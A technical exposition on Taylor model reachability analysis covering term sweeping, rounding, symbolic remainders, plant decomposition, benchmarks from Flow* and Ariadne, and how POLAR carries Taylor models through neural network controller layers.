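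1. Take the next term of the polynomial and compute an interval that contains its range over the domain.
2. If this interval lies inside $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, add it to the remainder and delete the term.
3. Otherwise, leave the term in the polynomial.

The result is still a valid enclosure, because at every point of the domain the deleted term has a value inside the interval that replaced it.

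The test applies to the term's range, not its coefficient. The two can differ greatly in a flowpipe, where time is one of the variables. For the equation $\dot x = 2 + x^2$ with $x = 1 + 0.5y$ at the start of the time step, Chen derives an order-4 expansion with eleven terms. The table lists seven of them, with their ranges for $y \in [-1, 1]$ and a time step of 0.02.

| Term | Degree | Range | Swept at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
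|---|---|---|---|
| $3t^2$ | 2 | $[0, 0.0012]$ | no |
| $0.25y^2t$ | 3 | $[0, 0.005]$ | no |
| $2.5yt^2$ | 3 | $[-0.001, 0.001]$ | no |
| $5t^3$ | 3 | $[0, 0.00004]$ | yes |
| $0.75y^2t^2$ | 4 | $[0, 0.0003]$ | no |
| $4.67yt^3$ | 4 | $[-0.000037, 0.000037]$ | yes |
| $7t^4$ | 4 | $[0, 0.0000011]$ | yes |

The three swept terms have the largest coefficients in the expansion, so a test on coefficients would have kept them. A degree limit of 3 would have kept $5t^3$ and removed $0.75y^2t^2$, which is more than seven times as large.

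### Scaling the variables first

Computing a range for every term takes time, so tools choose variables that make it trivial. They replace each coordinate of the initial set by its midpoint plus its half-width times a new variable $z \in [-1, 1]$. For the small test case from *Verisig 2.0*, this gives $x_1 = 0.85 + 0.05z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.55 + 0.05z_2$. No power or product of the new variables can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the largest absolute value of a term is that of its coefficient. A tool makes this substitution once, at the start, and every later polynomial in the initial state has variables in $[-1, 1]$. Time is an exception in Flow\*, which treats powers of time as part of the coefficient.

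In the cubic example from the previous section, where $x \in [-0.5, 0.5]$, the polynomial for the state after two control steps ended with $\tfrac{1}{144}x^7 + \tfrac{1}{1296}x^9$. These two coefficients are 0.0069 and 0.00077, and the others are larger, so comparing coefficients with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ would remove nothing. Substituting $x = 0.5z$ into the whole polynomial gives

$$x_2 = 0.125z + 0.0130z^3 + 0.000651z^5 + 0.0000543z^7 + 0.0000015z^9.$$

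Now the last two coefficients are below the threshold. Sweeping them adds $\pm 5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ to the remainder, the same as truncating at order 5, but no one has to choose that order in advance.

On a wide domain, by contrast, a test on unscaled coefficients can remove a large term because its coefficient is small. If $x$ ranges over $[2, 4]$, the term $0.00001x^7$ reaches 0.16. Removing it is still valid if the tool adds its full range to the remainder, but this makes the remainder far too wide.

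Scaling also explains why sweeping works best with small initial sets. If every half-width is 0.05, scaling multiplies the original coefficient of a degree-$d$ term by $0.05^d$, which is 0.000125 for cubic terms and 0.00000625 for quartic ones. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a quartic term stays in the polynomial only if its original coefficient is above 1.6 in magnitude. If the same plant starts from a box of half-width 1, scaling does not shrink the quartic terms.

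### Even powers and rounding errors

A swept term with only even exponents, such as $0.00003z^2$, extends the remainder on one side only, so it adds half the width that $0.00003z^3$ would. This helps less as the number of variables grows, because a smaller share of the terms have only even exponents. At order 4, they make up 5 of the 14 non-constant terms with two variables, but only 90 of the 1,819 with 12 variables.

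Rounding errors enter the remainder in much the same way as swept terms, through a bound that depends on the domain. Neher and colleagues demonstrate this by adding the Taylor models $1 + x + [0, 0.125]$ and $1 + 0.3333x + [-0.0001, 0.0001]$ over $x \in [-1, 1]$ on a computer that stores four decimal digits per number. The exact sum of the linear terms is $1.3333x$, but the computer can store only $1.333x$. The leftover $0.0003x$ lies in $[-0.0003, 0.0003]$, and adding this interval to the two remainders gives $2 + 1.333x + [-0.0004, 0.1254]$.

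Chen's Flow\* instead stores every coefficient as a narrow interval and rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, which requires computing each product in an interval multiplication twice. The intervals widen as the computation goes on, so the tool regularly replaces them with single numbers and adds the cut-off parts to the remainder to keep the enclosure valid.

Flow\* users can choose the numerical precision, and Chen's example files use 53 binary digits, the same as double precision. Rounding a coefficient near 1 then introduces an error of about $10^{-16}$. The thresholds in these files range from $10^{-12}$ down to $10^{-20}$. A threshold as low as $10^{-20}$ barely affects accuracy but removes very few terms.

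Rounding can also create terms that should have cancelled. In double precision, $0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3$ gives about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ instead of 0. If these three numbers are coefficients of the same monomial, the polynomial keeps a spurious term that every later multiplication has to process. Any threshold above that value moves the term into the remainder, which barely grows.

### COSY Infinity and Ariadne

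Sweeping goes back to COSY Infinity, the software in which Berz and Makino first implemented Taylor models. They considered a cutoff threshold necessary for any practical implementation and described it as garbage collection, the programming term for freeing memory that is no longer needed. COSY stores coefficients as floating-point numbers, so the remainder has to account for every rounding error. *Taylor models and floating-point arithmetic* (2003) proves that COSY's algorithms for adding two Taylor models, multiplying them, and multiplying one by a number still return valid enclosures.

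Ariadne, another tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, has its own Taylor model implementation because COSY was not open source. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) describes this implementation. Like COSY, Ariadne uses floating-point coefficients, but it stores the remainder $[-e, e]$ as a single number $e$ instead of an interval. It scales all variables to $[-1, 1]$, so removing a term with coefficient $c$ replaces $e$ with $e + |c|$, rounded upward.

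Storing the remainder as a single number $e$ takes less space than storing an interval and makes updates easier, but a single number cannot represent a one-sided range. Sweeping $0.00003z^2$ adds $\pm 0.00003$ in Ariadne, twice the width that Flow\* adds. A tool with symmetric remainders could avoid the extra width by adding half the coefficient to the constant term and the other half to $e$, since $z^2$ lies within $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac12$.

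The definition of Ariadne's Taylor models does not include an order, so the size of the polynomials depends on the sweeping rule. The user can choose among several rules, called sweepers, which trade accuracy for speed in different ways. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* calls good sweeping schemes "a crucial ingredient" in the efficiency of the arithmetic.

The benefit of deleting terms also depends on how a tool stores its polynomials. Ariadne uses a sparse format, which lists only the terms that are present, each with its exponents. Deleting a term shortens the list, so later multiplications have fewer pairs of terms to process. A dense format reserves a place for every possible coefficient, so a swept term becomes a zero and takes up as much memory as before. However, a dense format does not need to store exponents, which can make it the better choice for polynomials in few variables.

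Mistakes in moving terms into the remainder would invalidate every safety proof that relies on this step. Collins, Niqui and Revol therefore developed Taylor models in the proof checker Coq, representing them as sparse polynomials with floating-point coefficients. Their paper, *A Taylor Function Calculus for Hybrid System Analysis*, presents this work as part of a framework for verifying Ariadne's numerical algorithms.

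### How much error one sweep adds

Each swept term lies in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, so removing $s$ terms from a polynomial adds at most $\pm s\varepsilon$ to its remainder. In the cubic example, this bound is $\pm 2 \times 10^{-4}$, but sweeping added only $\pm 5.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The gap is usually larger in long polynomials, where most swept terms are far below the threshold.

Flow\* sweeps after every multiplication, so the error of a time step is the sum of the errors from all its multiplications, each rescaled by later operations. Errors from evaluating the plant's differential equation shrink the most, because Flow\* then integrates over the time step, which multiplies them by at most 0.005 if the step is 0.005. Errors from substituting the current state into the plant's local expansion are not reduced this way. They go directly into the Taylor model that starts the next step,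 and then grow or shrink like the rest of the remainder.

By the bound $s\varepsilon$, the threshold should fall as the number of variables rises if the guaranteed accuracy is to stay the same. A polynomial in two state variables and time has at most 35 terms at order 4, so $\varepsilon \approx 3 \times 10^{-8}$ is enough to guarantee that sweeping adds no more than $10^{-6}$ to the remainder. With 12 state variables there are up to 2,380 terms, and the same guarantee requires $\varepsilon \approx 4 \times 10^{-10}$. In practice, users raise the threshold as variables are added, because otherwise the computation takes too long. Chen's benchmarks use $10^{-12}$ for systems with two or three variables, $10^{-10}$ for four or five, and $10^{-9}$ for seven or nine.

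The effect of using a single threshold for all state variables also depends on the units of the model. If a position is in millimetres instead of metres, its coefficients are a thousand times larger and fewer of them fall below $\varepsilon$. A threshold that suits the position could remove terms that matter for an angle in radians, whose coefficients may all be small. Scaling the initial set does not solve this, because it changes the variables of the polynomials but not the units of their values.

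The same problem arises over time if the controller works well. In the cubic example, the linear coefficient halves at every control step, from 0.125 after two steps to 0.00006 after thirteen. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the tool would then sweep the linear term too, leaving a polynomial that no longer depends on the initial state. A threshold of $10^{-12}$ would postpone this to the 39th step.

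### The line-circuit test

Chen and colleagues tested how well Flow\* 1.2 handles systems of increasing size on a model of a transmission line, a chain of capacitors, resistors and diodes. The state variables are the voltages along the chain, and each diode adds an exponential term to the equations. They reduced the constant in the exponent from 40 to 5 because the very different time scales in the original model make it hard to integrate. In the continuous version, the input current is $\sin 5t$. In the hybrid version, the current is constant, then falls linearly, then is constant again.

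| Variables | $\varepsilon$ | Order | Largest time step, continuous version | Continuous | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{-12}$ | 3–6 | 0.03 | 1.4 s | 2.3 s |
| 4 | $10^{-10}$ | 3–6 | 0.01 | 56 s | 48 s |
| 6 | $10^{-8}$ | 4 | 0.02 | 73 s | 243 s |
| 8 | $10^{-8}$ | 4 | 0.01 | 176 s | 851 s |
| 10 | $10^{-7}$ | 4 | 0.005 | 205 s | 904 s |
| 12 | $10^{-7}$ | 4 | 0.005 | 402 s | 1,933 s |

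As the number of variables increased from 2 to 12, the threshold rose by a factor of 100,000 and the running time of the continuous version by a factor of 287. The order, the time step and the initial guess for the remainder also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of $\varepsilon$.

From 6 to 8 variables, the threshold stayed the same, the largest time step halved, and the continuous version's running time increased by about 140 percent. From 8 to 10 variables, the largest time step halved again, but the threshold rose tenfold and the running time increased by only 16 percent. From 10 to 12 variables, no setting changed and the running time nearly doubled. The hybrid version follows the same pattern, with increases of 250, 6 and 114 percent. This suggests that raising the threshold saved a lot of time between 8 and 10 variables, but it doesn't prove it, because Flow\* could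 choose time steps below the maximum and the number of steps it took is unknown.

The circuit's structure probably also helped. Each voltage depends directly only on its neighbours, so terms that combine distant voltages should start out small, and sweeping can remove many of them. A neural network controller would usually couple the variables more strongly.

The test also does not show how much the higher thresholds reduce accuracy, because Chen and colleagues report only its running times. They still recommend a higher threshold for systems with more than six variables if computation at high orders takes too long.

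### Computing terms before removing them

Sweeping is limited because a tool has to compute a term before it can check whether the term is small. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point this out in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* and conclude that sweeping "may not essentially improve the scalability" of the method.

The third control step of the cubic example shows both the wasted work and the saving. After sweeping, the state is $y = 0.125z + 0.0130z^3 + 0.000651z^5$ plus a remainder, and the next state is $y\,(0.5 + y^2/6)$.

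1. Squaring $y$ takes nine coefficient products and gives five terms, from $z^2$ to $z^{10}$. The last two are below $10^{-4}$, so the tool sweeps them, adding $[0, 1.7 \times 10^{-5}]$.
2. Dividing by 6 and adding 0.5 leaves four terms.
3. Multiplying by $y$ takes twelve products and gives six terms, from $z$ to $z^{11}$. The tool sweeps the last three, adding about $\pm 1.7 \times 10^{-5}$.

The new state is $0.0625z + 0.00684z^3 + 0.000427z^5$, which again has three terms. The tool discarded five of the eleven terms that the two multiplications produced, but it needed only 21 coefficient products. If it had started from the full five-term polynomial and swept nothing, it would have needed 75, and the new state would have had 14 terms, up to degree 27. The fourth step also needs fewer products, since it starts from three terms instead of 14.

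The work needed to multiply two polynomials therefore depends mainly on how many terms remain after earlier sweeps. Suppose sweeping holds each polynomial in a 12-variable problem to 500 terms out of a possible 2,380. Multiplying two of them then takes 250,000 coefficient products instead of 5.7 million, about a twenty-third as many. The result may again have up to 2,380 terms, most of which the tool then sweeps into the remainder.

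Chen and Sankaranarayanan's objection is strongest when few terms are small. If $x$ starts in $[-1, 1]$ in the cubic example, all five terms of $x_2$ exceed $10^{-4}$, and after the third step seven terms remain instead of three. With many variables, a large initial set and strong coupling, most of the possible terms can stay above any threshold that keeps the remainder acceptable. Sweeping then removes almost no terms, and testing them takes a little time.

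A tool can sometimes bound small terms without computing them individually. Ariadne does this for its affine models, which consist of a constant, linear terms and an error bound. The product of two such models contains a quadratic term for every pair of variables. Ariadne bounds these terms together by adding up the absolute values of the linear coefficients in each factor and multiplying the two sums. With 12 variables, this takes one multiplication instead of 144. At higher orders, a tool could treat the small coefficients of each factor in the same way, but several small products can add up to a term that would have been worth keeping.

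Chen and Sankaranarayanan instead prevent many terms from arising by replacing selected state variables in the differential equation with intervals, which splits the plant into smaller systems.

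## Keeping past remainders symbolic

Truncation and sweeping both put error into the remainder, and the wrapping effect enlarges the remainder at every later step. Over a long run, this growth can add far more error than the removed terms did. A tool can avoid much of this growth by keeping the old remainder box unchanged and storing the matrices that later steps apply to it.

### A rotating square

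If we rotate an axis-aligned square by 45°, the smallest axis-aligned box around it is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ times as wide as the original square. Rotating this box by another 45° and boxing it again multiplies the width by $\sqrt 2$ again, although the original square, now turned by 90°, would fit into a box of its own size. After nine such rotations, the box is $(\sqrt 2)^9 \approx 22.6$ times as wide as the original square.

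A tool can instead multiply the nine rotation matrices and apply the product to the original square. Nine turns of 45° add up to 405°, which is equivalent to a single turn of 45°, so the final box is only 1.41 times as wide as the square. Boxing after every third turn gives three rotations of 135°, each of which widens the box by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, for a total factor of 2.83.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through Moore's version of this example, the equations $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -x$, whose solutions circle the origin. Boxing a square of width 0.1 every 45° makes it grow to width 1.6 in one full revolution. Each boxing after a rotation by $\theta$ multiplies the width by $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$.

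Shorter steps make the wrapping effect worse. One revolution multiplies the width by 16 if it takes eight steps, but by about 480 if it takes 360 steps of 1°. A tool that shortens its time step to reduce truncation errors therefore also wraps more often. If it stores the matrices and boxes for 100 steps before merging them into a single box, the factor falls from 480 to about 2.1.

In a real computation, every step also adds a new error. Suppose each 45° turn adds $\pm 0.01$ to both coordinates, and the initial set has no remainder. The table shows the half-width of the remainder.

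| Turns | Boxed every turn | Boxed every third turn | Boxed only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 98.9 | 1.24 | 0.29 |

In the last column, the remainder grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, because the errors only add up. In the other two columns, it grows exponentially.

### Linear plants first

Flow\* 1.2 already stored errors this way for linear plants, $\dot x = Ax + d$, where $d$ is a disturbance that can vary within a box. Every time step of length $\delta$ multiplies the state by the same matrix $\Phi = e^{A\delta}$ and adds a contribution from the disturbance. If $B$ is a set containing all possible contributions from one step, the total effect of the disturbance after $i$ steps lies in

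$$B + \Phi B + \Phi^2 B + \cdots + \Phi^{i-1} B.$$

According to Chen, the tool stores the interval part of $B$ as a support function, which gives the distance a set extends in any chosen direction. Support functions make it easy to apply a matrix to a set or to add two sets, and neither operation requires a new box.

Chen tested this on a helicopter model with 29 variables. With order 70 and a time step of 0.2, Flow\* covered 30 time units in 198 seconds, while the standard Taylor model method produced no result in two hours. SpaceEx, a specialised tool for linear systems, needed at least 340 seconds to compute octagonal enclosures, and its final enclosure contained the one from Flow\*. Some of the improvement over the standard method comes from the linearity of the plant rather than from symbolic storage, since a linear plant has a known solution formula and Flow\* can skip the repeated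 remainder checks.

### Splitting a nonlinear step

A nonlinear plant has no single matrix that applies at every step. Chen and Sankaranarayanan extended the method to such plants in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* by treating the linear part of each step separately. The local expansion of time step $i$, evaluated at the end of the step, has the form

$$c_i + \Phi_i\, y + N_i(y),$$

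where $y$ is the state at the beginning of the step, $c_i$ is a constant, $\Phi_i$ is the matrix of linear coefficients and $N_i$ contains all terms of degree 2 or more. The expansion also has an error interval $I_i$.

Substituting the Taylor model of the current state, $p_{i-1} + R_{i-1}$, for $y$ gives

$$\Phi_i\, p_{i-1} + \Phi_i R_{i-1} + \big[\,c_i + N_i(p_{i-1} + R_{i-1}) + I_i\,\big].$$

The tool evaluates the bracket with ordinary Taylor model arithmetic, which produces a polynomial $S_i$ and an interval $J_i$. The new polynomial is $p_i = \Phi_i p_{i-1} + S_i$, and the new remainder is $R_i = J_i + \Phi_i R_{i-1}$. The standard method would box $\Phi_i R_{i-1}$ at this point. Expanding $R_{i-1}$ in the same way, and then every earlier remainder, gives

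$$R_i = J_i + \Phi_i J_{i-1} + \Phi_i\Phi_{i-1} J_{i-2} + \cdots + \Phi_i \cdots \Phi_2\, J_1.$$

Each $J$ is a box from one step, and the matrix in front of it represents the combined effect of the linear parts of later steps. A box stored with such a matrix is called a symbolic remainder.

The terms that a tool truncates or sweeps while evaluating the bracket go into $J_i$. They still add their own width, but repeated boxing under later linear maps no longer inflates it.

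### The two queues

The algorithm has one queue for matrices and one for intervals, both empty at the start. In time step $i$, the tool does the following.

1. Compute the local expansion and its error interval $I_i$, as in the standard method.
2. Evaluate the constant and nonlinear parts on the current state to get $S_i$ and $J_i$.
3. Compute the flowpipe for this time step with ordinary Taylor model arithmetic and add it to the results.
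4. Multiply every matrix in the first queue by $\Phi_i$ from the left, then append $\Phi_i$ itself.
5. Multiply each stored interval by its matrix and add the results to $J_i$, which gives $R_i$.
6. Append $J_i$ to the second queue and start the next step from $p_i + R_i$.

After three steps, the first queue contains $\Phi_3\Phi_2\Phi_1$, $\Phi_3\Phi_2$ and $\Phi_3$, and the second contains $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$. The remainder is $J_3 + \Phi_3 J_2 + \Phi_3\Phi_2 J_1$. The product $\Phi_3\Phi_2\Phi_1$ would matter only if the initial set had a remainder.

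The flowpipe in the third item has an ordinary boxed remainder, and the tool checks this flowpipe against the unsafe states. But the next step starts from the smaller $R_i$, so the wrapping in one flowpipe does not carry over to the next.

Computing an interval for $R_i$ is simple. If a box is centred at zero and has half-width $w_s$ in coordinate $s$, its image under a matrix $M$ has half-width

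$$\sum_s |M_{rs}|\, w_s$$

in coordinate $r$. Adding these half-widths for all stored intervals loses nothing further, because the largest value of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their largest values. The tool uses this box for the current step's calculations but keeps the original intervals and matrices in the queues.

### What remains approximate

Only the linear part avoids repeated boxing. To evaluate $N_i$, the tool needs an actual interval for $R_{i-1}$, and it includes the result in $J_i$ as a new box.

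Suppose the plant's expansion contains the term $0.1y^2$, and the state is $y = z + r$, where $z \in [-1, 1]$ comes from the initial set and $r \in [-0.01, 0.01]$ is the remainder. Squaring $y$ gives $z^2 + 2zr + r^2$. The first term stays in the polynomial, while the other two contribute $\pm 0.1 \times 0.0201$, or about $\pm 0.002$, to $J_i$. A fifth of the old remainder is therefore counted a second time, as if it were an unrelated error. If the state ranged over only $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the share would be about a fiftieth. The term $2zr$ is linear in $r$, but its coefficient depends on $z$, so a fixed matrix cannot represent it. Symbolic remainders therefore work best when the set of states is small enough for each step to be nearly linear.

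Dependence is also lost through the controller. In the cubic example, the remainder grows by a factor of 1.5 at every control step, even if the tool tracks the plant's matrices. The plant's matrix for $x$ and $u$ is $(1,\ 0.5)$, so applying it to two independent errors of equal size gives 1.5 times that size. The factor would fall to 0.5 only if the tool also recorded that the error in $u$ is roughly $-1$ times the error in $x$. In POLAR, Huang and colleagues adapted symbolic remainders to the network's layers, which reduces the error that builds up inside the controller.

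Preconditioning chooses better axes for the interval bounds. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, it reduces the new error $I_i$ of each step, while symbolic remainders limit how old errors accumulate, so a tool can use both.

### Cost and queue length

At step $i$, the tool has to update $i - 1$ matrices and multiply each by its own interval. Over $N$ steps, this adds up to $N(N-1)/2$ matrix products, or about 125,000 for 500 steps and 12.5 million for 5,000 steps. The matrices also take up more memory with every step.

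Chen and Sankaranarayanan therefore set a maximum queue length $M$. When the queues reach this length, the tool clears them and computes the next remainder by the standard method, as a plain interval. The queues then refill, starting from that interval. With $M = 0$, the algorithm is the same as standard Taylor model integration.

They describe the resulting amount of computation as linear in $N$ and quadratic in $M$. The quadratic growth applies to each stretch between two clearings, which takes about $M^2/2$ matrix products. A run has about $N/M$ such stretches, so the total is roughly $NM/2$. For $N = 5{,}000$ steps and $M = 100$, that is 250,000 products, a fiftieth of the number without a limit.

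These products take less computation than polynomial arithmetic. For a plant with 12 state variables, multiplying two matrices takes 1,728 scalar multiplications. Even with $M = 400$, updating a nearly full queue takes about 690,000, while multiplying two full order-4 polynomials for the same plant can take 5.7 million. Symbolic remainders also add no terms to the polynomials, since the tool stores the matrices separately.

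A longer queue usually gives better accuracy, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan state, but not always. Boxing the rotating square every second turn causes no growth, because the square has turned by 90° each time. Boxing every third turn does cause growth, even though it happens less often. In a nonlinear plant, the rotation per step changes along the trajectory, so it is hard to time the boxing this way.

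### The Higgins–Sel'kov test

The enzyme model on which Flow\* failed, even with a higher order and a shorter time step, shows how much the method can help. It is the Higgins–Sel'kov oscillator,

$$\dot S = v_0 - k_1 S P^2, \qquad \dot P = k_1 S P^2 - k_2 P,$$

where $S$ and $P$ are the concentrations of an enzyme's substrate and product. The coefficients vary slightly around $v_0 = k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 1.00001$, and the initial set is $S \in [1.99, 2.01]$, $P \in [0.99, 1.01]$.

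| Remainders | Order | Time step | Time reached | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 6 | 0.02 | 4.44 | – |
| Intervals | 7 | 0.002 | 4.51 | 182 s |
| Symbolic, $M = 400$ | 6 | 0.02 | 10 | 18 s |

The third run covered all 10 time units with the same order and time step as the first, so symbolic remainders account for the difference. It took 500 steps, which means the tool had to clear the queues only once, around time 8.

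The model's equations explain why the second run gained so little. Near the equilibrium at about $S = P = 1$, small deviations circle with a period of about 6.3 time units and hardly grow or shrink, much like the rotating square. If a tool encloses these deviations in a box at every short time step, their bound grows by a factor of about 5.7 per time unit, or about 30 million over 10 time units. Shorter steps do not reduce this rate. The initial set is some distance from the equilibrium, where the rates differ, but the two runs failed at nearly the same time, which fits this pattern. The second run had completed about 2,250 steps when it failed, compared with 222 in the first.

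### Remainders as polynomial variables

A tool can also turn a remainder into a new variable of the polynomial. The interval $[a, b]$ becomes

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}\,z, \qquad z \in [-1, 1],$$

and the polynomial then carries the error through nonlinear operations as well. In the squaring example above, this would keep the term $2zr$, which a matrix cannot represent.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* applies this to controllers that choose their commands by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps. Each gradient step involves predicting several future states. When the remainder of a predicted state exceeds a threshold, the tool replaces it with a new variable. Later, it bounds all terms that contain this variable and moves them back into the remainder, so the number of variables does not keep growing.

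The tool treats the remainders of the planned commands similarly. For a quadcopter model with six state variables, the plan covers four steps with two commands each, so the commands alone can add eight variables. At order 3, this raises the maximum number of terms per polynomial from 84 to 680.

The tool verified five seconds of operation (50 control steps) in 4,237 seconds for the quadcopter and 19,570 seconds for a cart balancing a pole. The initial sets were tiny, with the quadcopter's starting position varying by only $10^{-5}$ metres in each direction. Adding new variables for the predicted states made little difference for the quadcopter. For the cart, the bounds diverged after it reversed direction unless the tool added variables for both the predicted states and the planned commands. Much of the running time comes from the gradient formulas, which have tens of thousands of terms for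 the cart, so these totals do not show how much time the extra variables add.

### Splitting the plant into smaller systems

Chen and Sankaranarayanan developed symbolic remainders partly to make decomposition, another way of limiting polynomial size, workable. Decomposition reduces the number of variables in each polynomial before the tool computes any terms. It starts from a graph linking each state variable to the variables in its differential equation. If no path leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$, the starting value of $x_j$ never appears in the polynomial for $x_i$. Cutting a few links can therefore split a plant into independent systems with fewer variables each.

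Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators, a standard test model, have the equations

$$\dot x_1 = y_1, \quad \dot y_1 = y_1 - y_1x_1^2 - 2x_1 + x_2,$$
$$\dot x_2 = y_2, \quad \dot y_2 = y_2 - y_2x_2^2 - 2x_2 + x_1.$$

The oscillators affect each other only through the last term in each line. Replacing $x_2$ in the first line with an unknown input $u_2$, and $x_1$ in the second with $u_1$, leaves two systems with two variables each. At order 4, each polynomial can then have up to 35 terms instead of 126. For larger plants, an optimisation program groups the variables to cut as few links as possible while keeping each group below a set size.

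The inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be any continuous functions of time that stay within certain intervals, and the tool has to find these intervals at every time step. It guesses each one by widening the current range of the replaced variable by a distance $\sigma$, then computes flowpipes for the smaller systems. If the replaced variables stay within the guessed intervals, the enclosure is valid for the original plant too. If not, the tool increases $\sigma$ or shortens the time step. Once a guess is valid, the tool shrinks the intervals to the ranges it has just computed and repeats the calculation, so that each system narrows the inputs of the others.

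The decomposition depends on symbolic remainders because the intervals that replace variables can be wide. An interval for $x_2$ cannot be narrower than the current range of $x_2$ over all starting states, however short the time step. The disturbance that made standard Flow\* fail in the enzyme test was only $\pm 0.0002$, whereas the replaced variables in one decomposition test start with ranges of $\pm 0.1$. The effect of these ranges enters the remainder at every step, and repeated boxing would multiply it.

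Symbolic remainders do not restore the lost connection between the systems. Chen and Sankaranarayanan bound the resulting error at time $t$ by

$$\frac{E}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right),$$

where $E$ is the largest error that the replacement causes in the derivatives, and $L$ limits how strongly the derivatives respond to changes in the state. The bound still grows exponentially with time, so the method needs weak links or short runs.

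The tests of the combination checked whether each tool could prove that all states at the end of a run lie in a given target set. The models describe biological and chemical systems, and the table gives the width of the initial set in each variable.

| Model | Variables | Flow\* | Decomposition with symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laub–Loomis, width 0.02 | 7 | 32 s | 18 s |
| Laub–Loomis, width 0.1 | 7 | 113 s | 31 s |
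| Laub–Loomis, width 0.2 | 7 | 557 s | 87 s |
| Genetic model, width 0.04 | 9 | 560 s | 133 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 15 | 295 s | 117 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 30 | failed | 515 s |
| Coupled cells | 17 | over 1 hour | 389 s |
| Coupled cells | 29 | over 1 hour | 1,775 s |

For the Laub–Loomis model, the decomposition splits the variables into a group of three and a group of four. At order 4, this limits the polynomials to 70 and 126 terms instead of 495. The advantage grows from about 2-fold to 6-fold as the initial set gets wider, and at the largest width the final enclosure is slightly larger than that of Flow\*.

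The table does not separate the effect of the decomposition from that of the symbolic remainders, which used queue lengths from 80 to 300. The decomposed runs on the coupled cells and oscillators also used time steps up to ten times as long. Shorter tests allow a fairer comparison because most used the same order and time step for both methods. For the 29-variable cell model, the decomposition reduced the running time from 22.1 to 0.69 seconds and made the enclosure 3 percent wider.

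Chen and Sankaranarayanan also applied the method to a platoon of three cars, with 12 state variables for their positions, speeds and directions. The outer cars have human drivers, whose steering and acceleration can vary within given limits. The middle car adjusts its speed according to its distance from the other two. A safety monitor would have to predict, within one second, whether the cars could come too close during the next 0.99 seconds, so that a backup controller could take over in time.

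In 100 randomly chosen situations, the decomposed computation took 0.68 to 0.81 seconds, compared with 6.2 to 8.2 seconds for Flow\* at the same order and time step. This was about ten times faster, and fast enough for the monitor. The method suits the cars well because the middle car's equations contain only two variables from the other cars, their positions along the road. Replacing these two with intervals leaves three systems with four variables each, and at order 4 the limit falls from 2,380 terms per polynomial to 126. The run also had only 33 time steps, so errors had little time to accumulate.

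The method would be less suited to a neural network controller that reads all 12 variables. If the tool replaced a variable with an interval before passing it to the network, it would lose the cancellation between that variable and the command.

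## How POLAR carries a Taylor model through a network

At every control step, POLAR expresses the network's command as a Taylor model in the initial state variables, building the model one layer at a time. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, it replaces 192 activation functions with polynomials, and each replacement adds an error that the weights of later layers multiply.

### One layer

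The algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe starts from the Taylor models of the current state and repeats the same steps for every layer.

1. Multiply the vector of incoming Taylor models by the layer's weight matrix and add the biases, which gives a Taylor model for each neuron's input.
2. Compute an interval that contains each neuron's input.
3. Choose a polynomial that approximates the activation function on this interval, and bound its error.
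4. Substitute the Taylor model of the neuron's input into this polynomial, truncating at order $k$.
5. Add the bound on the activation error to the remainder.

Take the small test case with $x_1 = 0.85 + 0.05z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.55 + 0.05z_2$, and suppose the first layer contains the neuron $\tanh(2x_1 - x_2 - 0.65)$. Its input is $0.5 + 0.1z_1 - 0.05z_2$, which lies in $[0.35, 0.65]$. Around the middle of this interval, with $d$ as the distance from 0.5, the order-2 Taylor polynomial of $\tanh$ is $0.4621 + 0.7864d - 0.3634d^2$, and its error is at most 0.00066. Substituting $d = 0.1z_1 - 0.05z_2$ gives the neuron's output:

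$$0.4621 + 0.0786z_1 - 0.0393z_2 - 0.0036z_1^2 + 0.0036z_1z_2 - 0.0009z_2^2 + [-0.00066,\, 0.00066].$$

This polynomial has six terms, the maximum for two variables at order 2. If the next layer also uses quadratic activation polynomials, it squares sums of such polynomials. The result can have up to 15 terms, and truncation again leaves at most six.

The variables in every layer are still $z_1$ and $z_2$, the coordinates of the initial set. A polynomial of order $k$ in $n$ variables therefore has at most $\binom{n+k}{k}$ terms, however many neurons the network has. A wider layer needs more Taylor models, but not larger ones. For 12 state variables at order 4, a layer of 64 neurons has at most 64 polynomials with 1,820 terms each, or 116,480 coefficients. If the tool instead gave each neuron's error its own variable, there would be 76 variables, and a single polynomial could have 1.6 million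 terms.

The computation for weighted sums grows faster with layer width than the computation for activation functions. Suppose a layer and the one before it each have $w$ neurons, and each polynomial has $s$ terms. The weighted sums take about $w^2 s$ coefficient products. Applying a degree-4 activation polynomial takes three polynomial multiplications per neuron, or up to $3ws^2$ products for the whole layer. The activations therefore take more computation until the layer has more than $3s$ neurons. With 1,820 terms, that threshold is over 5,000 neurons, so for typical controllers the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the width. With two state variables and 15 terms, the weighted sums take more computation above 45 neurons.

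Approximating each neuron separately also keeps the activation polynomials small. ReachNN, an earlier tool, approximated the whole network with a Bernstein polynomial in all its inputs, so the number of coefficients grew exponentially with the number of inputs. An activation function has only one input, so a degree-4 polynomial for it has five coefficients.

### Taylor and Bernstein polynomials

POLAR has two ways of choosing the activation polynomial. The first is the Taylor polynomial around the middle of the neuron's input interval, with a remainder from Taylor's theorem. This requires the activation function to have enough derivatives on the whole interval.

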